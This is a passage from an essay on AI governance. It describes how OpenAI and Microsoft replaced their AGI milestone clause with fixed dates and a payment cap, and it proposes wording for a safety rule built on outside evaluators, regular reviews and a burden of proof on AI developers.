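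The panel never had to decide. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive but still runs to 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison inferred from the wording that the clause no longer applied. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel and any duty to announce AGI were also dropped. The immediate cause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, was OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break their contract.

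Replacing the milestone with dates and a cap was a good solution. Both companies wanted to know what they would owe and for how long, and dates and a cap make that clearer than any definition of AGI could. It is harder to replace the milestone in a safety rule with a date, because a dangerous ability may arrive before then. The rule can still set dates for reviews, so that a company has to check for the ability regularly even if it sees no reason to.

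### Who decides, and who has to prove it

Independent resolvers also have limits. The AI Security Institute needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. The institute tested the model before release, but published its results two weeks after OpenAI's system card. Outsiders also depend on the developer for access, though a company that must prove its model is below a threshold has a reason to grant it quickly.

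A safety rule could combine an outside resolver with regular reviews and a burden of proof on the company:

> Every two months during training, and again before release, the company gives an outside evaluator its strongest model with the safeguards off. The stricter rules apply while the evaluator is deciding, and afterward unless it finds less than a 5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The evaluator may start a review at any time and publish its verdict without the company's approval, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The company may make the threshold stricter at once, but loosening it affects only models whose training starts at least six months later.

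The 5% threshold comes from assuming that a late "yes" is 20 times as bad as a false one. It will cause many unnecessary delays, because 19 in 20 models with exactly a 5% chance of having crossed would turn out not to have crossed. The last two sentences of the wording keep a company from relaxing it for a model that is about to fail.

Such a rule binds only the companies that adopt it. Haigh cites the institute's estimate that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the best models, and he expects some downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A late verdict would leave defenders less time to prepare for them.
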